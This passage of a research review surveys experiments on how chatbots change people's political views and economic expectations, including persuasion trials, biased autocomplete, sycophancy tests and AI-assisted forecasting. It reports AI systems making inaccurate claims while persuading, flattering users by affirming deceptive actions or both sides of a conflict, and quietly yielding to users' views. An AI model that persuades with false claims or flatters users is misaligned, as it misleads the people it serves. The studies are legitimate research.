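*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' average final rating with that of people who had no such chat, so the main results describe average ratings, not how widely ratings varied.

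A chat moved people by about 10 points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by about 7. Chats moved people 41% more than messages did with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained among GPT-4o's participants, so a shift of 10 points had shrunk to about 4.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and a six-turn conversation was not clearly better than a single generic message. The samples were large enough to detect a two-point difference, so they should have revealed an advantage as large as the one in the British experiments. GPT-4 may have been worse at debating than later models, or people's views on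 these two subjects may be unusually hard to change.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.

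Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point on average, even when the model had details such as the user's age, party and reasons for their opinion. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring either. This makes convergence more plausible, because a chatbot can persuade very different people with much the same arguments.

The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Changes in training and instructions did not always move persuasiveness and accuracy in the same direction.

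| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing, at each turn, the reply that another model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model on conversations that had persuaded people | No clear difference | +4.9 |
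| Telling a model to use made-up information | No clear difference | −2.5 |

The second and third rows concern open models. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Made-up information didn't persuade people any better, so the false claims look like a by-product of making many claims. Having many figures in a reply about next year's prices is therefore not a sign that the reply is reliable, although ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to exaggerate the evidence.

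The advantage of factual arguments may also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no benefit overall. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Persuading voters, and competing with human persuaders

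Elections are a harder test, since many voters have already chosen a side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters more than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. The paper reports that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

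These figures are also averages, but we can still infer effects on dispersion from them. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already supported the candidate being promoted, and had a stronger effect on people who opposed that candidate. If every American had talked to the same pro-Harris chatbot, the two camps would have moved closer together, because Trump supporters would have moved further than Harris supporters. The camps would have moved apart if each had talked to a chatbot that favored its own candidate.

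The other experiments fit this pattern. In the British conversations, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each person's existing view, which brought people closer to their opponents on the issue but did not usually make them respect those opponents more. Persuasive chatbots can therefore bring a population's views closer together or push them further apart, depending on whether everyone hears the same side, the side they oppose or the side they already hold.

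It is less clear whether chatbots persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between LLMs and human persuaders. But results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and the most recent model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

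Chen, Kalla and Le found that later models were more persuasive than campaign advertising. In August 2025, they assigned some participants to watch a video arguing that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The video raised the share who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. In a separate test on the minimum wage, chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points. The estimated effect of a campaign video was 5.9 points, but that estimate comes from an earlier experiment because a technical fault replaced the video in this test with a blank page.

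The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots. The campaigners' video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns and could answer objections. A chatbot may be more persuasive only because people spend longer with it. Chatbots might also have this advantage in shaping public expectations, but only if people are willing to spend that time.

Suspicion of political bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT was instructed to truthfully defend the view of most academic economists on an economic policy question where the participant disagreed with them. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. If only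 one party's supporters distrusted a chatbot's economic forecasts, those forecasts could widen the gap between the two parties' expectations.

### Conversations without instructions to persuade

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer to ordinary chatbot use, where the model usually hasn't been instructed to change the user's mind. Its 4,088 American participants each used one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed policy proposals with the model as a discussion partner, and the rest talked about travel as a control.

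The researchers wanted to know how large the chatbots' influence was and whether it was good. They compared it with deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens answers a set of questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the same questions again. Across 65 proposals, talking to an LLM tended to move average opinion in the same direction as these polls had, while talking about travel did not.

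Hewitt and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable. That is a reasonable reading, but an average can move in the right direction either because people learned something or because the chatbot flattered them, and the researchers warn that these two processes may work differently. Moving closer to the benchmark also doesn't show that a forecast is correct, since a group of well-informed citizens can agree on one that turns out wrong.

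The six LLMs had similar effects on people's opinions, with no significant overall difference between them. This was true even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how enjoyable it was.

Unlike the persuasion experiments, *DeliberationBench* also reports how spread out opinions were. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 rose by 0.11 for questions on US politics and 0.10 for AI policy. In the deliberative polls, it had fallen by 0.13. The increase was statistically significant on its own, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). The chatbots clearly didn't produce the convergence seen in the polls, but it is unclear whether they made opinions more spread out.

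An increase this small could occur even if the chatbots never flattered anyone. Suppose opinions begin with a standard deviation of 3, and conversations move people by random amounts unrelated to their initial views. If those movements have a standard deviation of 0.8, the new standard deviation is √(3² + 0.8²), or about 3.1. Chatbots could produce this result by giving different people different arguments. People also answer questions a little differently the second time, which is why the comparison with the travel group matters so much.

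Similarly, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was practically unchanged after the LLM conversations. People in a deliberative poll have to listen to someone who disagrees with them, whereas a chatbot user can change the subject when the chatbot describes an opposing view.

### Climate and history

Twelve of the 65 proposals in *DeliberationBench* concerned climate and energy, including targets for cutting emissions from fossil fuels. The evidence that opinion moved in the same direction as in the polls combines these with proposals on voting, taxes and benefits, so it doesn't establish a separate effect on climate. An apparent difference between the models' effects on emissions targets disappeared once the researchers accounted for having compared twelve topics, since chance could easily produce one such difference among that many.

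Climate was also among the political subjects in the British experiments. In both cases, the researchers measured attitudes, not expectations. Someone who begins to support a tougher emissions target may now expect more warming, or may have learned that the target would cost less than they thought. Neither experiment can distinguish these explanations or show whether chatbots make people more hopeful or fearful about the climate.

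A chatbot can also influence people without discussing an issue with them. Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* in which 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Participants then answered questions about labour strikes and about using school lessons to promote social justice.

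Participants' answers averaged 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's summaries, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from tone and emphasis. A forecast could influence people in the same way by listing five true reasons why prices may rise and only two why they may fall.

The effect is modest, at 2.5% of the scale's length. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, thinks they found an effect because few people have firm opinions about these two events, and expects that summaries of the September 11 attacks would have had none. By this reasoning, chatbots should change expectations about unfamiliar technologies more easily than expectations about food prices, which people can check every time they shop.

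The experiment also included deliberately slanted summaries. The liberal version moved liberals, moderates and conservatives, but the conservative version mainly moved people who were already conservative. Dolan reports averages rather than the spread of opinion, but the conservative text would have tended to widen the gap between the two sides. People can therefore move further apart after reading the same slanted text if it sways only those who already agree with it.

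### When the chatbot moves more than the person

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) measured changes in both the person and the chatbot. 266 Americans considered controversial questions, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to start on the opposite side. Others read a statement opposing their view and could search the web.

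People who debated GPT-4o changed their answers by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale. People who only read a statement changed theirs by 0.75 points, and chance could easily explain the 0.12-point difference. GPT-4o's own position, measured by asking it for a rating after the conversation, changed by 1.19 points. The distance between person and chatbot fell from 3.5 to 1.7 points.

This result does not contradict the large British experiments, where conversation changed people's views by about 3 points out of 100 more than a written message did. That is equal to 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two results are close partly by chance, because *Beyond One-Way Influence* counts changes in either direction, not only changes towards the chatbot. An experiment of this size also could not reliably detect such a small difference. It is better evidence that chatbots yield to users than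 that users keep their views.

GPT-4o gave way further when it had details about the user, such as their age, job and initial opinion, with its position changing by 1.48 points. Personal stories also tended to change its position. After one participant described how compulsory community service had led them to enjoy volunteering, GPT-4o moved closer to their view. Similarly, if someone asking a chatbot about inflation mentions that their rent has just gone up sharply, the chatbot could adjust its forecast to fit that experience, though the forecast would appear independent.

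Participants reported that the chatbot had ended up closer to their position, but by much less than the researchers measured. Such users may think they have tested their view against an opponent, when the chatbot had already conceded much of the argument.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* measured the distance between each person's views and their chatbot's, which doesn't directly show how far apart people are from each other. If two users with opposite views each persuade their chatbot to move toward their own view, the users may still be exactly as far apart as before.

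### Writing with an AI assistant

People can also absorb a chatbot's opinions while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a GPT-3 writing assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

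A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University developed this approach in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in March 2026. The assistant offered biased sentence completions while people wrote about social issues, including the death penalty, standardized tests and voting by people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

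According to the study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, participants' attitudes "converged toward the AI's position". This means that their attitudes moved closer to the assistant's position, but not necessarily closer to one another.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale, which is in the same range as the shifts from openly persuasive conversations. People's opinions shifted even if they didn't accept the suggested text. Most people didn't notice the bias or its effect on them, and warnings made no meaningful difference. Warnings did help in the ChatGPT experiment on economics, perhaps because an argument is easier to resist than an autocomplete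 suggestion.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that suggestions work by changing how people come up with ideas. People normally search their memory, but with an assistant they judge and develop the ideas it offers. This could matter a great deal for expectations, because someone who starts from a suggestion about next year's prices may never recall what they pay for rent and shopping.

The researchers in these experiments chose the assistant's bias, so the results show what effect a bias can have, but not how often ordinary assistants have one. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines the bias that a model adds without being instructed to. It compares people's posts about feminism with versions generated by Google's open model Gemma 3. It includes only versions that stayed on the author's side of the issue, since people would probably reject the others. Even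 so, most of these versions were more favourable to feminism than the originals.

A bias of this kind could reach people who never use a chatbot. LinkedIn, for example, offers an AI writing feature. If thousands of people accept slightly more optimistic versions of their posts about AI and jobs, their readers will see more optimism than the writers feel. Readers could then adopt what looks like the common view, even if the writers' own expectations don't change.

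### Whether agreeable chatbots push people apart

Sycophancy could slow or reverse these shared shifts in belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* measures sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without a statement of the user's mistaken belief. An answer counts as sycophantic if the model adopts the user's mistake after answering correctly without the statement. Training models to be warmer can make such answers more common.

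*When the market asks no price* cites research in which LLMs were 50% more sycophantic than people, affirming users' actions even when those actions involved manipulation or deception. In another test it cites, models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Affirming both sides is the pattern most likely to divide people, since an optimist and a pessimist would each be told they are right.

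These are tests of models, however. *Technological folie à deux* simulates longer exchanges. In one simulation, an artificial user first wonders whether colleagues deliberately left them out of a lunch, and the user and chatbot then reinforce each other's suspicions. The researchers gave the artificial user a tendency to look for confirmation, so the simulation illustrates how a belief can grow but can't show how often this happens in people.

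In the experiments on voters, a chatbot that supported a person's preferred candidate slightly strengthened that preference. The effect was smaller than that of hearing the other side. The chatbot was told to argue for the candidate, not to please the user, so it is an imperfect substitute for a sycophantic chatbot. Still, the experiments provide some human evidence that hearing one's own side can make people's views more extreme.

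*Beyond One-Way Influence* gives a rough idea of how far a chatbot moves toward a user's position. GPT-4o moved about a third of the way from its assigned position to the user's, and about 42% of the way when it had information about the user. In the earlier arithmetic, where users give a chatbot's answer a weight of 0.3, these shifts would reduce the fall in the standard deviation from 30% to 20% and 17%, respectively, so convergence would continue but more slowly.

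An ordinary chatbot might move further toward the user's view, since this one was instructed to take the opposite side. If chatbots moved all the way to the user's view or a little past it, the same arithmetic would predict unchanged or slightly higher dispersion, as in the *DeliberationBench* results. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible explanation for the lack of convergence but did not test it.

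Another possible explanation is that a discussion of tax policy usually has no single answer for people to converge on. If a chatbot presents both sides, a conservative and a liberal can each pick the arguments they prefer. A chatbot asked about next year's inflation may give a single figure, which leaves less room for choice. Chatbots that fail to unite people on policy could therefore still bring their forecasts closer together.

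A direct test would randomly vary how agreeable the chatbot is and compare the spread of people's answers as well as the averages. It would also need to include people with opposing initial views, because in a group of only pessimists, a sycophantic chatbot could make everyone more pessimistic without changing the spread.

### How far the results apply outside experiments

Most participants in these experiments signed up for paid online surveys, so they may have paid closer attention than ordinary users do. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. Long conversations full of information changed people's attitudes the most, but it is unclear how many people would choose to have them in their spare time.

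The participants did show some interest of their own. In the British experiments, they could stop after two turns without losing their basic fee, but they continued for seven on average. In *DeliberationBench*, they sent more messages than required, and 72% called the conversation enjoyable. This only partly answers the objection, because people who have set aside time for a survey have less reason to leave than someone using a chatbot between other tasks.

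The effect on a whole population could therefore be much smaller than the effect on participants. Suppose a conversation moves people's beliefs by 10 points and 4 points remain a month later. If one person in ten has such a conversation, the population's average will have moved by only 0.4 points after a month.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some may have resisted for that reason, while others may have reported a change in their views to help the researchers. The effects that lasted a month are harder to explain this way.

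In other respects, experiments may underestimate a chatbot's influence. Researchers usually assign the topic, whereas someone deciding whether to buy a car has chosen the question and needs an answer. Ordinary users can also return to a chatbot many times. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Those experiments suggest that small effects can build up, although they did not involve conversation.

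The objection about attention is strongest for long debates and weakest for autocomplete, which influenced people even when they rejected its suggestions. It is also weak for short summaries, which take no more effort to read at home than in a survey. The 0.1-point shift after reading about history may therefore be a better guide to the effects of everyday use than the much larger shifts produced by determined attempts to persuade.

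## Experiments on economic expectations and on forecasting with an AI assistant

A single figure can change people's inflation forecasts considerably, so researchers need to know how much a conversation adds to that effect. The experiment by Coibion and colleagues offers a benchmark, since simple figures lowered people's average expectation by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. The full statement that the Federal Reserve issued after its meeting had about the same effect, so the extra text seems to have added almost nothing. The effect of the simple figures disappeared within six months.

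People began with very different forecasts, but every treatment reduced disagreement. Different kinds of people with the same starting forecast mostly reacted the same way. The main exception was an article from *USA Today*, which people with low incomes or less education discounted more than others did. Plain information can therefore make expectations more alike for a few months without any AI. A chatbot matters more than plain information if its effect is larger or lasts longer, or if it reaches people who would never have looked up the figure.

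Coibion and colleagues also tracked what people bought, using scanner records and later surveys. People who came to expect more inflation spent more each month over the next six months, but they bought fewer cars, houses and other expensive items. Pass-through from expectations to spending can therefore be positive for groceries and negative for cars in the same population.

### A five-minute conversation about inflation

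People's spending responds to their expectations much less than standard economic models predict. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) propose that people often don't know what to do with a forecast. Someone who expects higher inflation could buy a car now, pay down a mortgage or move money out of a bank account. With so many options, they may do none of them. If this explains the weak response, advice should change how people act on their expectations.

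In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil recruited about 4,000 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both the inflation rate and the conversation, and a control group got neither. Everyone then answered questions about their expectations and spending plans, and divided an imaginary windfall among assets.

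The inflation figure is meant to change expectations at random. As Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2024) explain, randomizing who gets the information also randomizes who revises their beliefs. If those people then spend differently from the rest, researchers can attribute the difference to the revised beliefs. This assumes that the figure affects spending only by changing expectations. A conversation breaks that assumption, because an AI can tell people to spend less without changing their forecasts. Comparing all four groups avoids this problem.

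The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Group | Expected inflation | Planned monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | $3,000 |
| Inflation figure only | 4% | $3,020 |
| AI conversation only | 6% | $2,900 |
| Both | 4% | $2,980 |

Without the AI, expecting two points less inflation raises planned spending by $20, a pass-through of −$10 per point. Among people who talked to the AI, the same change raises planned spending by $80, a pass-through of −$40 per point. The conversation also cuts planned spending by $100 among people who still expect 6% inflation. If it had cut planned spending by $100 regardless of expectations, the group with both the conversation and the lower expectation would plan to spend $2,920, and pass-through would still be −$10 per point.

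In the real experiment, people mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations translated into planned and actual spending. But the conversation left people's uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

Tests of forecasting accuracy would miss this kind of influence. A chatbot could change how much people spend through its answers to questions about their budgets, even if its inflation forecasts were excellent or it gave none. Gorodnichenko and Heil expected the advice to determine whether spending rose or fell. An assistant that told people to stock up before prices rose could increase spending among those who expected the most inflation, while one that told them to save could reduce it.

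The timing may have affected both the questions and the advice. According to Quartz (2026), the median household in the New York Fed's June survey expected inflation of 3.7% over the next year, the highest since September 2023. Households expected rents to rise by 8.3% and medical costs by 9.4%. People who expect such increases have good reason to ask about their budgets, and cutting back is an obvious answer. When prices are stable and wages are rising, people might ask about investments instead and get quite different advice.

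Some people may also have changed their plans because they spent five minutes thinking about money, whatever the AI recommended. The control group had no conversation, so comparing it with the AI group doesn't separate this effect from the effect of the AI's advice. A better comparison would give some people a conversation about another topic. *DeliberationBench* used travel as the other topic, and *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) compared people who discussed personal problems with people who discussed hobbies. That paper's full title adds that the advice "does not improve their well-being", so people's willingness to follow advice is poor evidence that it helps them.

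### Similar beliefs and similar responses

A chatbot can make people respond to their beliefs in the same way without making the beliefs more alike. Suppose three households all expect 6% inflation. One would spend an extra $300 now, another would change nothing, and the third would cut its spending by $300, so their average spending would stay the same. If a chatbot persuades all three to cut spending by $150, they still expect 6% inflation, but their average spending falls by $150 and their responses no longer differ.

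In this case, a survey of inflation expectations would show no change, but shops' sales would change because the household that spent more no longer offsets the household that spent less. A central bank that uses expectations to predict spending would make mistakes, even if its survey measured those expectations perfectly.

Giving people the same rule for responding to expected inflation can even make their spending differ more. Suppose three households expect inflation of 2%, 6% and 10%, and each cuts its monthly spending by $10 per point of expected inflation. They cut $20, $60 and $100, with a standard deviation of about $33. If a chatbot persuades them all to cut $40 per point, the cuts become $80, $240 and $400, and the standard deviation rises to about $131. It rises because the households respond more strongly to expectations that are as far apart as before.

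People who accept the same forecast may still act on it differently, so beliefs can also converge without responses converging. Researchers therefore need to measure the dispersion of expectations, of responses and of spending separately. Gorodnichenko and Heil's main result is about pass-through, and a change in average pass-through doesn't establish that households responded more alike. Their question about the imaginary windfall could help test this, because people who had talked to the AI may have chosen more similar mixes of assets.

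### Whether a longer conversation adds anything

Another trial could show whether a back-and-forth conversation changes expectations more than a single reply from the same kind of chatbot. Ash et al. (2026), in *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, registered a plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans from their weekly survey. A chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives each participant one of two accounts of Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Federal Reserve. The hawkish account presents him as inclined towards higher interest rates to control inflation, and the dovish account as inclined towards lower rates. Some participants have one brief exchange with the chatbot, while others have a structured conversation in two phases.

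| Account of the new chair | Single exchange | Structured conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | About 500 people | About 1,000 people |
| Dovish | About 500 people | About 1,000 people |

The registration dates from June 2026 and contains no results. The main outcomes include people's expectations about interest rates, inflation and the longer-term economy. If the hawkish and dovish groups differ more after the long conversation than after the short exchange, conversation makes the account more influential. If the gaps are equal, one reply has as much effect as the long conversation, much as a single inflation figure had as much effect as the Fed's full statement.

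This comparison needs a large sample. By a rough calculation, the planned group sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between the two gaps. If people's inflation expectations have a standard deviation of four points, that is about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the effect of a simple figure in the experiment by Coibion and colleagues. The comparison could easily miss a smaller benefit from conversation. Ash et al. may be able to detect smaller differences by using participants' answers from earlier weeks to reduce random variation.

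The hawkish account may raise many people's inflation forecasts, although economists generally expect higher interest rates to lower inflation. Grigoli and colleagues report that about two thirds of American households think a rise in the Fed's interest rate leads to higher inflation. The reasons households give most often are that firms raise prices to cover their borrowing costs or that credit becomes more expensive. If two thirds of people respond to the hawkish account by raising their inflation forecast by 0.6 points and the rest lower theirs by 0.6 points, the average rises by 0.2 points, and two people who previously agreed can end up 1.2 points apart.

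Now suppose that a longer conversation persuades everyone that higher rates reduce inflation, and they all lower their forecasts by 0.6 points. The chatbot has made people interpret the news the same way, and two people who started with the same forecast still agree. Whether this is an improvement depends on the period. Grigoli and colleagues note that prices sometimes seem to rise in the first year after a rate increase, so the households' view isn't plainly wrong.

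Ash et al. also plan to ask about interest rates in situations that the conversation didn't cover, and about the steps by which interest rates affect the economy. These questions can help distinguish learning from copying, because someone who understands how interest rates affect borrowing should be able to apply the idea to a new case, while someone who has only accepted the chatbot's conclusion may not. Gorodnichenko and Heil found little change in understanding after an unstructured conversation, but a structured one might teach people more.

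Every participant in this trial gets the account from a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would react differently to the same words in a newspaper.

### How investors react to the AI label

In August 2024, researchers tested whether people believe a forecast less when it comes from AI. They gave 1,800 American investors the same forecast, a 5% return on the S&P 500 share index over the next 12 months, in wording taken from a real Goldman Sachs forecast. Only the stated source varied. Some investors read that the forecast came from analysts at the bank, some that the analysts had used advanced AI tools, and some that an AI model had produced it. Investors gave their own estimates before and after reading it, with €50 prizes for the five whose estimates came closest to the actual return.

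The investors initially expected an average return of 8.29%. If they updated with a learning rate of 0.39, as professional forecasters did for inflation, the 5% forecast would lower this average to about 7.0%. In general, the investors moved towards the forecast, but less so when AI was involved, even when human analysts had supposedly used it only as a tool. They rated AI about as capable as Goldman's analysts but trusted it less.

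Two follow-up experiments with 600 people each tested possible explanations. One replaced the generic AI with ChatGPT to test whether a familiar name would increase trust, and it did not. In the other, investors read the forecast and gave their new estimates before finding out who had made it. When they then learned that the source was AI, they found the forecast less credible, so they were reacting to the label rather than the text.

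People don't always see such a label, however. Someone who reads a newsletter that an analyst wrote with ChatGPT may not know ChatGPT was involved. They could then accept a stock market forecast that they would discount if they had asked ChatGPT for it themselves.

The label could also divide people. Women and Democrats responded more to AI forecasts than other investors did, and investors who knew more about AI responded more to forecasts that analysts and AI had made together. If everyone received the same AI forecast, the groups that trust it would move towards it and the others would stay closer to their original views. The gap between the groups could widen or narrow, depending on where each began. If Democrats already expected a return close to the forecast and Republicans expected a much higher one, most of the gap would remain because Republicans would trust the forecast less and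 move little towards it.

These experiments are more than two years old, and investors have since had time to get used to AI. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites recent surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for information or decisions, and finds that investors who adopted an AI assistant moved money towards index funds. People may also use a chatbot they consider less competent because it has other advantages. In research described in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, people consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI. But the fear of being judged can stop people from telling a human adviser about an embarrassing mistake. Someone who hides a large debt from a human expert might get better advice from a chatbot that knows about it.

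### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Forecasters can treat an AI's answer as one input among several, and check it before giving their own. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an LLM whenever they wanted. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Another group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

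Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. One question had extreme results that strongly affected these figures, and leaving it out raised the improvement to 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. So the quality of the advice probably mattered, but even bad advice was better than none. Perhaps the bad assistant's numbers were reasonable enough to stop people from making wild guesses.

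Schoenegger, Park and colleagues also tested whether the assistants made the group's forecasts less diverse and so reduced the accuracy of the combined forecast. They found no consistent evidence of this, but with only six questions they could easily have missed a modest effect. The study also used models that forecast much less well than today's best systems. Forecasters now have better reason to copy an AI's answer, which could make their forecasts both more similar and more accurate.

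The accuracy of a group's average forecast depends on how accurate the individual forecasts are and how much they differ. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Suppose inflation turns out to be 4%, and three people forecast 2%, 6% and 10%. With an assistant, each person moves halfway towards the assistant's forecast.

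| Assistant's forecast | People's final forecasts | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2%, 6%, 10% | 14.67 | 10.67 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 3.5%, 5.5%, 7.5% | 4.92 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| 9% | 5.5%, 7.5%, 9.5% | 14.92 | 2.67 | 12.25 |

Both assistants halve the standard deviation. The assistant that gives 5% makes individuals and the group more accurate, while the one that gives 9% hardly changes the average individual error but triples the squared error of the group's average. A researcher who measured only individual accuracy would conclude that the 9% assistant did almost no harm.

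An experiment with current models should report individual errors, the error of the average and the variance for each question. It should also include cases where the assistant is wrong, to test whether people notice. Giving some groups one shared assistant and others a mix of assistants would show how much a variety of models helps.

### Why simulated households can't settle the question

Researchers sometimes use LLMs in place of survey respondents, as in the Bank of England's test of GPT-3.5. Some also show the model a central bank message and ask again for its inflation forecast, which changes by different amounts in different models. A central bank could use such a simulation to find confusing wording before paying for a survey of real people, and Anesti and colleagues suggest using LLMs to help design surveys.

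But a change in a model's answer doesn't show that a chatbot has influenced anyone. The model predicts how a person would respond, based partly on what people have written about prices and surveys. Its training text may contain few examples of how a household behaves after several conversations with a chatbot. If the same LLM plays both the adviser and the household, the experiment also has the problem that weakened the lock-in simulation.

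The prediction may be wrong even when no adviser is involved. *HouseholdBench* (2026) tests models against the answers of real households in the New York Fed's survey. In one task, a model must predict how much a household's monthly spending has changed over the past year. It receives details of the household's finances, work and inflation expectations, along with national figures on growth, unemployment, prices and interest rates. The benchmark compares the model with the simple rule of predicting no change in spending.

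Suppose a researcher raises expected inflation for one of these households from 3% to 6% and changes nothing else. If the model then predicts spending growth that is 1.5 percentage points higher, its implied pass-through is 0.5 points for each point of expected inflation. That number describes how the model connects expectations with spending. To find out whether real households respond the same way, researchers still have to change real people's expectations and see what they buy.

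Simulations also depend on assumptions about what people will ask. When Gorodnichenko and Heil let real people talk to an AI about inflation, they mostly asked about their own budgets, whereas a researcher studying inflation expectations might reasonably program simulated households to ask for an inflation forecast.

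## Observations of investors, forecasters and chat logs

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use a chatbot, so users may differ from non-users in other ways. An investor who asks ChatGPT about shares may be more curious or more worried about money than one who doesn't, and either trait could explain why the two trade differently.

Researchers look for moments when access to a chatbot changed for reasons that had little to do with its users. When ChatGPT goes down unexpectedly, they can compare trading during the outage with trading at the same time on ordinary days. When people start using an assistant on different dates, researchers can compare those who have started with those who haven't yet. They can also compare forecasts or conversations before and after the release of a new model, but this gives the weakest evidence, because anything else that changed at about the same time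 could produce the same result.

### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT's launch

Spiro found that rival models make similar forecasting errors, and looked for signs that people had absorbed those errors. He took 179 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. Because the questions are the same in both periods, a change in the kind of question can't explain the result.

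The community's forecasts did move in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth as news came in. Spiro therefore estimated the pull of the outcome and the pull of the models together:

change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance, the models gave it 60%, and it happened. In the equation, the outcome accounts for a rise of about 3.7 percentage points in the community's forecast, and the models account for 0.5. The models' estimated effect was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for its coefficient ran from −0.027 to 0.073, which corresponds to a change of −0.5 to 1.5 points in this example.

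The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a pull as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise this to 80%, but his standard error implies that it would take about 1,300.

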